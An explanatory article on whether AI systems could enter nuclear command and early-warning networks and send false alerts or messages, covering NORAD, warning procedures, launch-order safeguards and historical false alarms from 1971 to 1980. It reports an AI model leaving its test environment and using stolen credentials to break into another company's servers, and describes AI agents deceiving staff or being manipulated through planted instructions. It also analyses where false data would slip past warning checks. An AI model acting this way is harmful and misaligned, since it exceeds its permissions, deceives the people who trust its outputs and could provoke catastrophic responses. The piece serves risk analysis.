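# AI access to military command and early-warning networks, and false messages to foreign governments

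## What these networks are and what the worry is

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send any order to do so. Early warning is the part of NC3 that uses satellites and radars to watch for missiles and aircraft, so that leaders have time to act. In North America, this is largely the job of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. The worry is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could get into these networks, or go wrong while working inside them, and send a false alert or a message that no government authorised. The home government might then believe an attack was under way, or a foreign government might mistake the message for a real one.

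How serious this is depends a good deal on what the networks do, and popular accounts often get that wrong, starting with NORAD.

### Who warns and who gives orders

NORAD dates from 1958. The Government of Canada, in *North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD)*, lists three missions: aerospace warning (detecting aircraft, missiles and space vehicles that might threaten the continent), aerospace control (policing the airspace of Canada and the United States with fighters on standby) and, since 2006, maritime warning. Its sensors include a chain of 47 radars along the Arctic coast from Alaska to Greenland. Both governments appoint the commander, who answers to both. By custom, according to the Government of Canada, the commander is an American general with a Canadian deputy.

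NORAD controls some weapons, but it does not order nuclear strikes. According to *North American Aerospace Defense Command*, a fact sheet from WADS, the western US air-defence sector, NORAD can intercept and if necessary engage any "air-breathing" threat, which includes aircraft and cruise missiles but not ballistic missiles. Its role in a nuclear decision is to judge whether North America is under attack. The NORAD commander makes that assessment from sensor data, according to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The assessment goes by emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior US military officer. US Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, validates missile warnings for areas outside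 North America.

The order to use nuclear weapons takes a different route, and only the president can give it. The Congressional Research Service (2024), the research arm of the US Congress, cites General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, who described his own role as giving advice. According to the think tank Brookings (2020), the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit", the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and Strategic Command executes it.

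Public accounts differ slightly on who sends a nuclear strike order. The US Department of Defense describes the order as going from the president to the National Military Command Center, the command post inside the Pentagon, and from there to the weapons. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) says that Strategic Command's operations centre sends the emergency action messages, the short coded and authenticated orders that reach missile silos, bombers and submarines. Neither account includes NORAD in this chain, so an intruder who controlled every screen there could badly frighten a president but would still have no channel for ordering a nuclear strike.

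Even frightening a president is dangerous. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US forces are ready to launch promptly on warning of an incoming attack if the president orders it, though the president does not have to.

An intruder would also face many separate systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 on the ground, in space and in the air, spread over several services and commands. Some links are ordinary telephone lines, and others are satellites hardened against nuclear effects. The United States built up these systems over decades and is now replacing much of what it has, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The mix of systems is hard for an outsider to learn, but Cortino and Murphy point out that the newer communications rely on internet-like networks, which may not have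 been tested under all the conditions that NC3 has to survive.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and each needs a way to link its weapons to its leaders. Russia and China have their own systems, and Wikipedia's *Nuclear command and control* names India's Nuclear Command Authority and Pakistan's National Command Authority as the bodies in charge in those countries. A false message sent from an American network to a foreign government would reach people who work under different rules, and outsiders know much less about most of those rules than about the American ones.

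All of these systems must meet a requirement that specialists call "always/never." The weapons must always work when the legitimate authority gives the order and must never work otherwise. Lindsay, a political scientist, stresses that meeting one half of this requirement makes the other harder to meet. Forces that can fire immediately are more likely to fire by mistake, and forces whose weapons are heavily locked are more likely to fail in a crisis. A false alert or a forged order threatens the "never" half, while jamming or deleting a real order is a different problem because it threatens the "always" half.

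### Three ways in

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal and tools such as a web browser, a command line and an email account. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, perhaps hundreds of times over. An agent can do harm without malice or a wish for war, because it may reach a narrow goal by a route that its operators did not foresee. In July 2026, an OpenAI model left its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, as WTOP News reported in *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026).

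Most people picture an AI breaking in from outside, either directed by a human attacker or unprompted. Lindsay thought that most nuclear states had some ability to attack another state's NC3, but he stressed how hard it is to gain remote access and then keep covert control. Such an operation needs long reconnaissance, detailed intelligence about one particular system, and engineering customized for it. He wrote this in 2019, before capable agents existed. Agents plausibly make the engineering easier, but it is less clear that they help an attacker learn how a closed system works when its documents are secret and no copy is available for practice.

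An AI system that was installed on purpose can also do damage, either by making a mistake or because an outsider manipulates it, for instance by planting instructions in a document it will read. General Anthony Cotton, while head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person has to act before anything happens. This does not help much if the person believes false output from the AI. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* relays a CNN account of US forces preparing to intercept a Chinese ship based on a chatbot-assisted intelligence report that turned out to be false.

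An AI that cannot reach a protected network may still trick an officer or technician who has access into acting on its behalf, by imitating a commander's voice or inventing a chain of emails. Lindsay finds this pattern in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the mad General Ripper is in effect a hacker because he fools loyal airmen into an attack that no legitimate authority ordered. Cortino and Murphy include AI-enabled deception among the threats that US NC3 must withstand. Disconnecting a network from the internet gives little protection against such deception, because the deceived person already has access.

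Real cases may combine these. An agent could trick a contractor to gain initial access, then feed bad data to an AI tool that the staff trust.

### Four conditions for harm

For a false alert or message to do harm, four things have to happen, and all of them:

1. The AI gets access to a network, or to a person or tool with access.
2. It can alter something there, or send something from there.
3. The people who receive the result accept it as genuine.
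4. They, or the government that they report to, react in a dangerous way.

The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, if each step had a one in ten chance, the whole chain would have a one in ten thousand chance. The assumption matters a lot, because an agent good enough to get in is more likely than most to be able to do something once there. A crisis also raises the last two probabilities together, since people who already expect an attack believe a warning more readily and have less patience for checking it.

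An intrusion can also be dangerous without any forged message if the defenders discover it and draw the wrong conclusion. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled harassment of NC3 subsystems could look like an attack on them, possibly with the wrong state getting the blame. The danger still depends on someone misreading the intrusion and reacting badly.

Much of the confusion in public discussion sits in the second condition, because "hacking NORAD" can mean at least four different achievements.

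Reading data is the mildest kind of intrusion. The intruder copies information without changing anything and benefits most if nobody notices, which is why states do this to each other in peacetime. The victim loses secrecy. The stolen information can help the intruder do something worse later, but copying it doesn't move any missiles, and it alarms no one until somebody finds out.

Altering a display is harder than reading it, because the intruder must be able to change data as well as see it, and because staff check what the display shows. US warning staff confirm the automated display by voice with the sensor sites, and they compare two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. A convincing fake would have to hold up against all of these checks for as long as they last.

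Sending a message also requires the right channel, the right format and any codes the recipient will check. Military units have to be able to authenticate an instruction before they act on it. A message to a foreign government goes through different channels from an order to a submarine, so being able to forge one is little evidence of being able to forge the other.

Launching a weapon is the most remote possibility, because it requires a valid order and then crews who carry it out. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. This is a statement of policy and can't prevent a launch by itself, but it describes how the American system is supposed to work.

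Evidence for one achievement is therefore weak evidence for the next. An agent that copies files from an unclassified government server has not come close to falsifying a missile warning. But an intruder does not need to achieve all four before something terrible can happen. An altered display could be enough if the people who see it believe it and act on it.

### From *WarGames* to 2026

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the danger begins when people who control real weapons receive a false warning of an attack. A teenager connects to a military computer, mistakes it for a game and starts a simulated war. According to IT Brew's summary, officers receive news of incoming missiles and raise the alert level. The machine locks them out and searches for launch codes only after that.

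President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, according to MEL Magazine, he recounted the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think", according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. All three accounts rest on one book, *Dark Territory* by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Lindsay is more careful and writes that the screening "allegedly" prompted the policy.

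On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (The White House, 1984), which describes government systems as "highly susceptible" to interception and unauthorised access. The directive created a steering group of cabinet members and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, national manager for the security of such systems. According to Kaplan (2016), its main author was Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former NSA analyst who had also prepared the answer to Reagan's question.

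The directive reflects very little of the film. The published text, which has at least one paragraph removed, mentions neither NORAD nor nuclear weapons. It is mainly about keeping information from foreign intelligence services. Authenticity, which a false warning violates, appears only once, in a definition. The directive replaced an earlier presidential directive on protecting telecommunications, so the government had already given the subject some attention before Reagan saw the film. Representative Jack Brooks objected to the new directive giving the NSA charge of civilian computers and sponsored a law to override it. BRG's *Nervous System* identifies this law as the Computer Security Act of 1987, which left the agency in charge of military computers only.

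The film *WarGames* was back in the press by March 2026, because of AI that armed forces had chosen to use. The AI company Anthropic, whose models already ran on several classified US networks, was in dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and an article in the German edition of Rolling Stone made the comparison in its title, *Hat niemand „WarGames“ gesehen?* ("Has nobody seen *WarGames*?"). The Hugging Face intrusion in July shifted attention to AI that enters networks without permission. People began to call 22 July "Skynet Day", after the military network in the *Terminator* films that attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States. WTOP News noted that no such system is at hand.

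In September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts by AI with no political decision behind them. The idea is at least as old as the film *WarGames*, but now there was a real intrusion to connect it to. On 1 December, Associated Press' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reported unauthorised activity in the networks of Canada's government, which runs NORAD jointly with the United States. The government warned that some public websites and services might go offline, a far less serious threat than a false missile alert.

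## How a missile warning is made, checked and passed on

The United States usually first learns of a missile launch when infrared satellites detect the heat of the exhaust. Radars on the ground check the detection, and officers pass the result up through conference calls that add participants and, if the danger looks real, eventually include the president. The checks a false warning met would depend on where it entered this route.

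### From the exhaust plume to the president

The satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which gives the US Space Force a continuous view of the Earth's surface. Knight-Boyle (2025) writes in *All the King's Weapons* that they would detect a ballistic missile almost instantly, while Cortino and Murphy put detection within minutes of liftoff. The satellites have to detect the missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning.

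Ground stations receive the data, and software and operators there turn it into an event report. Strategic Command described this work in a 2011 instruction, which it released with redactions in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, warns that newer rules may have replaced it but thinks the basic design still holds. Staff first have to distinguish a launch from aurora, solar glare and known satellites. They then work out from its position and direction whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and send the result to command centres by computer link or voice.

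Strategic Command treats sensitivity as adjustable. Higher sensitivity catches more real launches but produces more mistaken reports, and it concedes in the instruction that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders abroad accept more false reports in return for speed, because they may have very little time before a short-range missile lands. For an attack on North America, accuracy takes priority because the report may inform a nuclear decision.

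Most of the launches detected are real but harmless to the United States. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites, and hundreds may fly in a day during a war. So the staff spend much of their time deciding which launches matter.

The ground stations send their reports to NORAD in Colorado, to Strategic Command and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then give their commanders an initial assessment of how confident they are that an attack is coming. Knight-Boyle gives no scale for this confidence and no threshold for waking a president. The 2011 instruction refers to events "assessed as YES", so there is some kind of formal verdict, but how much evidence a yes requires is not publicly known. If the commander responsible for a region cannot make the assessment,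 Strategic Command makes it.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described the next stage to Knight-Boyle as a "graduated set of activities". Advisers use the warning data and any intelligence to try to confirm what is happening. More senior people then join, and eventually the president does too, if necessary. In a sudden massive attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer in charge at the Pentagon command center would probably bring the president in immediately. The command center calls the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects him to a secure line. Some people with experience of the process say the call could be as informal as ringing the president's mobile phone, but Kehler and another former official told Knight-Boyle that a formal procedure exists.

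Hayes reproduces counts from a 1985 thesis, in which routine conferences about missile launches more than doubled from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, and conferences to evaluate a possible threat quadrupled. Only six events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. Hayes found no comparable public figures for today.

Knight-Boyle's figures, with the flight time from Cortino and Murphy and the decision time from the Congressional Research Service, give roughly this timetable for a missile fired from land on another continent:

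| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Seconds to minutes after launch |
| First possible call to the president | A few minutes after launch |
| Radar picks up the missile | About 10 minutes after launch |
| President considers the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes available |
| Command center sends an order | About 1 minute |
| Silo-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
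| Warhead lands | Less than 30 minutes after launch |

The president could therefore be on the call before the radars have detected anything. Knight-Boyle points out that the president could order a launch on warning (after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands) without waiting for the radars. The president could also wait for the impact. The pressure to launch before impact comes mainly from the missiles in silos, which an incoming strike might destroy.

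A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time. Common estimates put its flight at around 10 to 15 minutes, though it could be shorter from close range. If the flight took 12 minutes, and sending the order and firing took three, nine minutes would remain to detect the missile, assess the report, find the president, brief him and hear his decision, probably with little time for careful checking.

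### What two kinds of sensor protect against

The main technical check is to compare data from infrared satellites and radar, a method the Congressional Research Service calls dual phenomenology. Infrared sensors detect heat, while radar sends out radio waves and measures what comes back. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume in satellite data, but radar will not detect a solid object moving along a missile's path. Similarly, a radar operator who mistakes space debris for a warhead can check whether any satellite detected a launch a few minutes earlier.

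The radars that do most of this work are in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, and Knight-Boyle gives their range as 3,000 miles. They track the missile in mid-flight and estimate where it came from and where it will land. Satellites alone are less good at estimating the landing point, which is needed to tell whether a launch is an attack on North America.

Two satellites can also watch the same plume. The 2011 instruction calls this stereo coverage, and it helps operators locate a missile in three dimensions. It isn't dual phenomenology, though, because both satellites measure heat and some things could mislead both.

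The second sensor also has to cover the right area. Strategic Command rates the coverage of its infrared and radar systems by colour. Under the 2011 instruction, a system is rated green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, so up to a quarter of that area can be out of view. If a satellite reports a launch from somewhere the radars do not cover, the lack of a radar track is poor evidence that the launch was false.

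Even when satellites and radar agree, they cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one, as Knight-Boyle notes. They also cannot predict the target of a hypersonic glide vehicle, which changes course after separating from its rocket. Greg Weaver, a former deputy director on the US Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that warning staff can have very high confidence, but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

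US satellites also carry detectors for nuclear explosions, but these can help check a warning only once the warheads should have landed. If the detectors have registered nothing by then, the warning was probably false or the missiles were not nuclear. A president who has already launched on warning learns this too late, because neither silo-based nor submarine-launched missiles can be recalled.

### The separate path of a launch order

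Once the president wants to consider nuclear options, the Pentagon command center opens a nuclear decision conference, according to Knight-Boyle. This call is separate from the conference that discusses the warning, which does not send a launch order. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with secure communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans.

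To give an order, the president first proves his identity with a code on the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day. The code shows only that the speaker is the president, though people often think it launches the missiles. The codes that unlock the weapons come in the emergency action message, which Knight-Boyle puts at about 150 characters. The message also contains the strike plan, the launch time and codes that crews use to check that it is genuine.

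The crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Each crew in the missile fields has two officers, who must turn their keys at the same moment. Five crews share responsibility for 50 missiles, which launch if two of the crews "vote" for it. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, including the captain, and about 15 minutes of preparation after the order arrives.

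Nuclear weapons also have their own locks. US Air Force doctrine describes permissive action links as systems that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon until an authorised code is entered. US safety rules also generally require at least two authorised people for any operation with a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes the purpose of these measures as to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so a lock may only delay someone until guards arrive.

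The main protection against a forged launch order is the secrecy of the codes. Having many people involved helps less than it sounds. The two-person rule is very good at stopping one officer who has gone mad or changed sides, but if a forged message carried valid codes, both officers would check it against their cards and find that it matched, and so would the other crews. The voting system makes this slightly worse, because it lets a launch go ahead even when three of the five crews refuse.

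The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) covers Strategic Command's calculation of the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and do everything needed to carry it out. This is the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A high probability is not evidence of how reliably the same crews would reject a message that was almost right.

### Why a false warning is easier to imagine

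The people who send and receive launch orders belong to the same organisation, so they can agree in advance what a genuine order looks like, for example that it carries a password, and reject everything else. Warning staff have no such arrangement with an attacker. They have to take seriously a launch that nobody announced, from an unexpected place, perhaps of a type they have never seen, and judge whether it is plausible.

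Rejecting a warning is also riskier than rejecting an order. A crew that receives a garbled order can reject it and wait for a proper one, but warning staff who dismiss a strange signal may lose half an hour's notice of a nuclear attack. They therefore have good reason to pass on reports that may later turn out to be wrong.

If a false warning convinced the president to order a launch, the order would be genuine and nobody would have to bypass the safeguards. The codes on the president's authentication card, known as the biscuit, would match, the emergency action message would carry valid codes, and the crews would be right to accept it. The safeguards all protect against someone other than the president giving the order, so they wouldn't stop an order from a president who had been misled.

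### A false entry at each stage

A false launch in the satellite data would produce an event report and, if it seemed to threaten North America, probably a conference. The radars would then have nothing to track, and after about ten minutes this would be strong evidence that the attack wasn't real, at least where the radars had good coverage. False radar data would conflict with the satellite data, which should show a launch but would not. To pass this check, someone would have to falsify both kinds of data, which come from separate sites, so that position, direction and timing agreed.

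A fault or intrusion in the processing software is more worrying, because the software combines the satellite and radar data. It could produce a report in which satellite and radar seem to agree although neither has detected anything. Dual phenomenology offers little protection, because it tests what the sensors measured and the false data enters after that. NORAD's computer errors of 1979 and 1980 were of this kind. The remaining check is to ask staff at the sensor sites directly, by voice, what their sensors show.

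Backups protect against software faults only if they differ from the main system. The 2011 instruction describes two satellite control sites that may run in parallel, with one as the prime site. If both run the same software, they may produce the same error. The five main radars belong to a single programme, so a fault in shared software could affect several of them. Lindsay recommends varied systems for this reason, but adds that they are harder to join together.

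Duplicate messages raise a similar problem. To guard against losing a message, the warning network sends the same event data over a fast link and over a slower one better able to survive an attack, and a computer then deletes the second copy. If the original message was false, both copies are false, and the second doesn't confirm the first. The same goes for reports from the separate network that warns US forces abroad, because it uses some of the same satellites and ground stations as the warning system for North America. An officer who saw both networks report a launch could easily mistake one source for two.

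A false missile warning is easier to catch if it appears at only one command. NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon command center all receive the information, so a phone call would show that only one of them was seeing missiles. If the error entered the data before it reached them, all three would see it, and their agreement would be very weak evidence of a real attack.

The 2011 instruction names the Canadian government and a British space operations centre among those who receive this warning information. A false American report could therefore reach staff in both countries through a channel they have every reason to trust, without anybody forging a diplomatic message. Hayes describes how operators handle false reports in the network that warns forces abroad. They send a cancellation, and if the system keeps producing errors, they can switch off its outgoing messages.

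To prevent accidental reports, that network also requires an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. The same person takes both actions, so the rule does not provide a second opinion, and it would not stop software that could send a report without the operator. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may drop the second action to save time.

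At the conference stage, false information could enter the call if someone imitated an officer's voice or a real officer repeated a false report in good faith. An impostor would face questions from people at other commands who have their own screens. A good-faith error is harder to catch because everyone on the call may be looking at the same bad data. Intelligence is the most useful outside check because it does not come from the warning sensors. It helps less in a crisis, when news of fighting may seem to confirm a false report. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, judges that such incidents could be much more dangerous in a crisis.

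The conference also depends on its communications. Under the instruction, sensor sites pass their reports by voice in set formats when the computers or data lines fail. This provides an alternative to the computers, but it is unclear from Hayes's account whether the voice and data lines share cables, switches or power. If they do, one failure could make the warning information confusing and also cut off the voice reports that could clarify it. Knight-Boyle adds that any of the president's senior advisers might be unreachable in the minutes available.

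A false launch order would face the strongest checks. If it lacked valid codes, crews should reject it and the locks should stay closed. It would most likely cause confusion, as officers tried to find out who sent it and whether the channel was still safe. The confusion could be serious if crews began to doubt real messages.

Public sources show that the system has backups, but not which software or links those backups share, so they don't establish whether two checks are really independent. The Congressional Research Service cites several reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing agency of the US Congress, but only on the cost and schedule of new systems. It also notes that the law requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. Congress separately ordered an independent review of cyber and other risks that might lead to unauthorised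 or inadvertent nuclear use. So people with access have looked at the question, but an outsider can't calculate how likely the checks are to fail together.

### Russia and China

Russia, like the United States, has warning satellites and ground radars, so it can in principle compare two kinds of evidence. Much less is known about who compares them, how confident they have to be and how quickly a warning reaches the president.

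The best-known part of the Russian system is Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". Outside descriptions generally present it as a Soviet-era backup for getting a launch order to the missile forces after an attack has killed or cut off the leadership. Johnson notes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter exists and is operational, but that its characteristics and capabilities are unknown. It is unclear how much of the launch decision it leaves to people. This evidence does not establish the popular belief that Perimeter would start a nuclear war by itself.

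According to outside descriptions, Perimeter waits for signs that nuclear weapons have already exploded on Russian soil. If those descriptions are right, a false missile warning should not be enough to set it off. Cortino and Murphy describe an American last-resort transmitter as well, a 1961 system that would have used a missile to broadcast launch codes if the leadership could no longer send them.

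China has traditionally had a different protection against false alarms. According to Johnson, it kept its nuclear warheads separate from its missiles, and there was no sign that it had given lower-ranking officers authority to launch. A country that has to join warhead and missile before firing cannot respond within minutes. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military have since described a move towards launch on warning, which would mean keeping at least some missiles ready to fire and relying on satellite and radar warnings to decide when to launch. China would then have less time to catch a mistake, so the quality of its warning checks, about which little is public, would matter much more.

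Johnson also suggests that an authoritarian government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials took part. He is speculating about incentives, not reporting what China or Russia has done. If he is right, such a system would have fewer people in separate offices who could notice that something was wrong, and the American checks depend heavily on such people.

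Each side also knows little about how the other handles a doubtful report. Hayes points out that many terms in the American instruction are unfamiliar even to US allies, let alone to adversaries. A Russian or Chinese officer who saw the United States react to a false alarm would have trouble telling a routine conference from preparations for an attack. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures.

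## False warnings from 1971 to 2018 and how they were caught

Most false indications of an attack go no further than a short conference among duty officers. Between 1971 and 2018, six false warnings went further and alarmed commanders, a head of state or a large part of the public. Four were missile warnings inside American, Soviet or Russian military networks, and two were emergency messages to civilians. No intruder caused any of them, but they are the best available evidence of how long a false warning can last and what stops it.

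### A false message with a valid code

On Saturday 20 February 1971, a teletype operator in Cheyenne Mountain, the Colorado complex that also held NORAD's command post, sent American radio and television stations a real emergency notice instead of the weekly test they were expecting. The message, quoted by the journalist Erin Blakemore, told stations that the president had directed it and that normal broadcasting would cease immediately. Its code word, "hatefulness", matched the one on the list that stations used to verify an emergency. According to Time, the notice went straight onto the wires of two news agencies, and scores of stations announced an emergency.

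The message went to broadcasters, so military forces had nothing to act on. Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons researcher quoted by Raw Story, says that officials told stations after about five minutes that the alarm was false, but that the warning centre took 40 minutes to resolve it. Time reports that the episode lasted 37 minutes. Cancellations sent without the right code word caused part of the delay, because stations following their rules had little reason to trust them.

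Staff at WTIC, a station in Connecticut, checked the alert, found that it was an error and never broadcast it, according to the WTIC Alumni Site. The code word correctly showed that the message came from the warning centre, but the operator there had sent the wrong message, so the staff needed information from another source to discover the mistake.

### NORAD's test data, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing NORAD's computers got into the live warning display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979), military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded an explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter. The warning appeared at the Pentagon command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. The system also sent such warnings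 automatically to command centers in Canada and Britain.

NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass missile raid. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, by the physicist David Wright (2015), describes a display with all the signs of a full attack on US bombers, missiles and command centres. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's command aircraft for nuclear war, without Carter on board. Wright writes that missile and bomber crews also went on alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had better access to the reports than Wright, but he also had a reason to be reassuring.

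According to Brown, officers determined in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the first test data.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon caught the error because they received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing. Within 60 seconds they had noticed things that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and tracking none, and the satellites had not detected any launches.

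The most dramatic evidence of how close this came to war is a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In Gates's telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

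The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November, but some details fit June 1980 better. One of its later postings says the November display showed 1,400 missiles, while the June 1980 fault began at 2:26 in the morning and scattered the digit 2 across the screens. Gates or Brzezinski may have combined the two incidents.

NORAD never fully explained how the test data got into the live display. Its commander, General James Hartinger, could not say whether a person, a computer or both were at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, and its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

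Brown assured Carter that the incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, the computer of a new radar that was not yet in service classified a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Generals were supervising both tests, so staff recognised the errors at once and no forces reacted.

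### Brezhnev's message to Carter

Newspapers reported the November false alarm within days, and on 13 November Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered an oral message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) passed the text to Carter. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there must be no errors in such matters, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was also troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time, and wrote that the world could then find itself on the brink without the American president knowing.

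American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom expected Moscow to use the alarm against the plan. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev's concern was reasonable. In a 1979 State Department memo, he asked whether Washington wouldn't worry if a similar false alert sent a dozen Soviet planes into the air. He added that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

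The alarm also worried American allies. The Dutch defence ministry urgently asked for information before an expected question in parliament, and the US embassy in Copenhagen reported a similar question there. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave diplomats at NATO a reassuring account to pass on. It attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. That alert never happened, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites.

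The US government replied on 4 December, three weeks after Dobrynin's visit, and called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviet government answered on 19 December that its concern had been "profound and natural".

It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the alert before the newspapers reported it. If Soviet officers had seen American aircraft taking off and feared an attack, an exchange like this would have been far too slow to calm them.

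### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee and traced the false missile counts to a device at NORAD that put warning data into messages for other command posts (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

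SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles, and some time later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched ones. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference automatically triggered other preparations, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

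The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), although all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they reached that conclusion because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

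The same component had produced a six-second false warning on 28 May, which staff dismissed immediately. After 3 June, engineers modified the software to recognise the error, and NORAD ran its equipment as it had that day in the hope of reproducing the fault. The error recurred on 6 June, but the modified software did not detect it at once, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was probable but not certain.

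### Counts, repairs and how close it came

Conferences about possible launches were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted these at the lowest level, the missile display conference:

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

All the routine warnings came from something a sensor had detected or from a change to the sensors. False information from computers or communications equipment was a separate problem. NORAD estimated that it occurred two or three times a year, but kept no records of it before June 1980.

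Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. One followed an error on 3 October 1979, when a rocket body falling out of orbit appeared on radar as a missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom was woken at four in the morning and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Another conference concerned real missiles, which the Soviet Union fired from near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. According to a document from the National Security Archive, one possible path reached as far as Oregon, and the conference ended after five minutes, once staff had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

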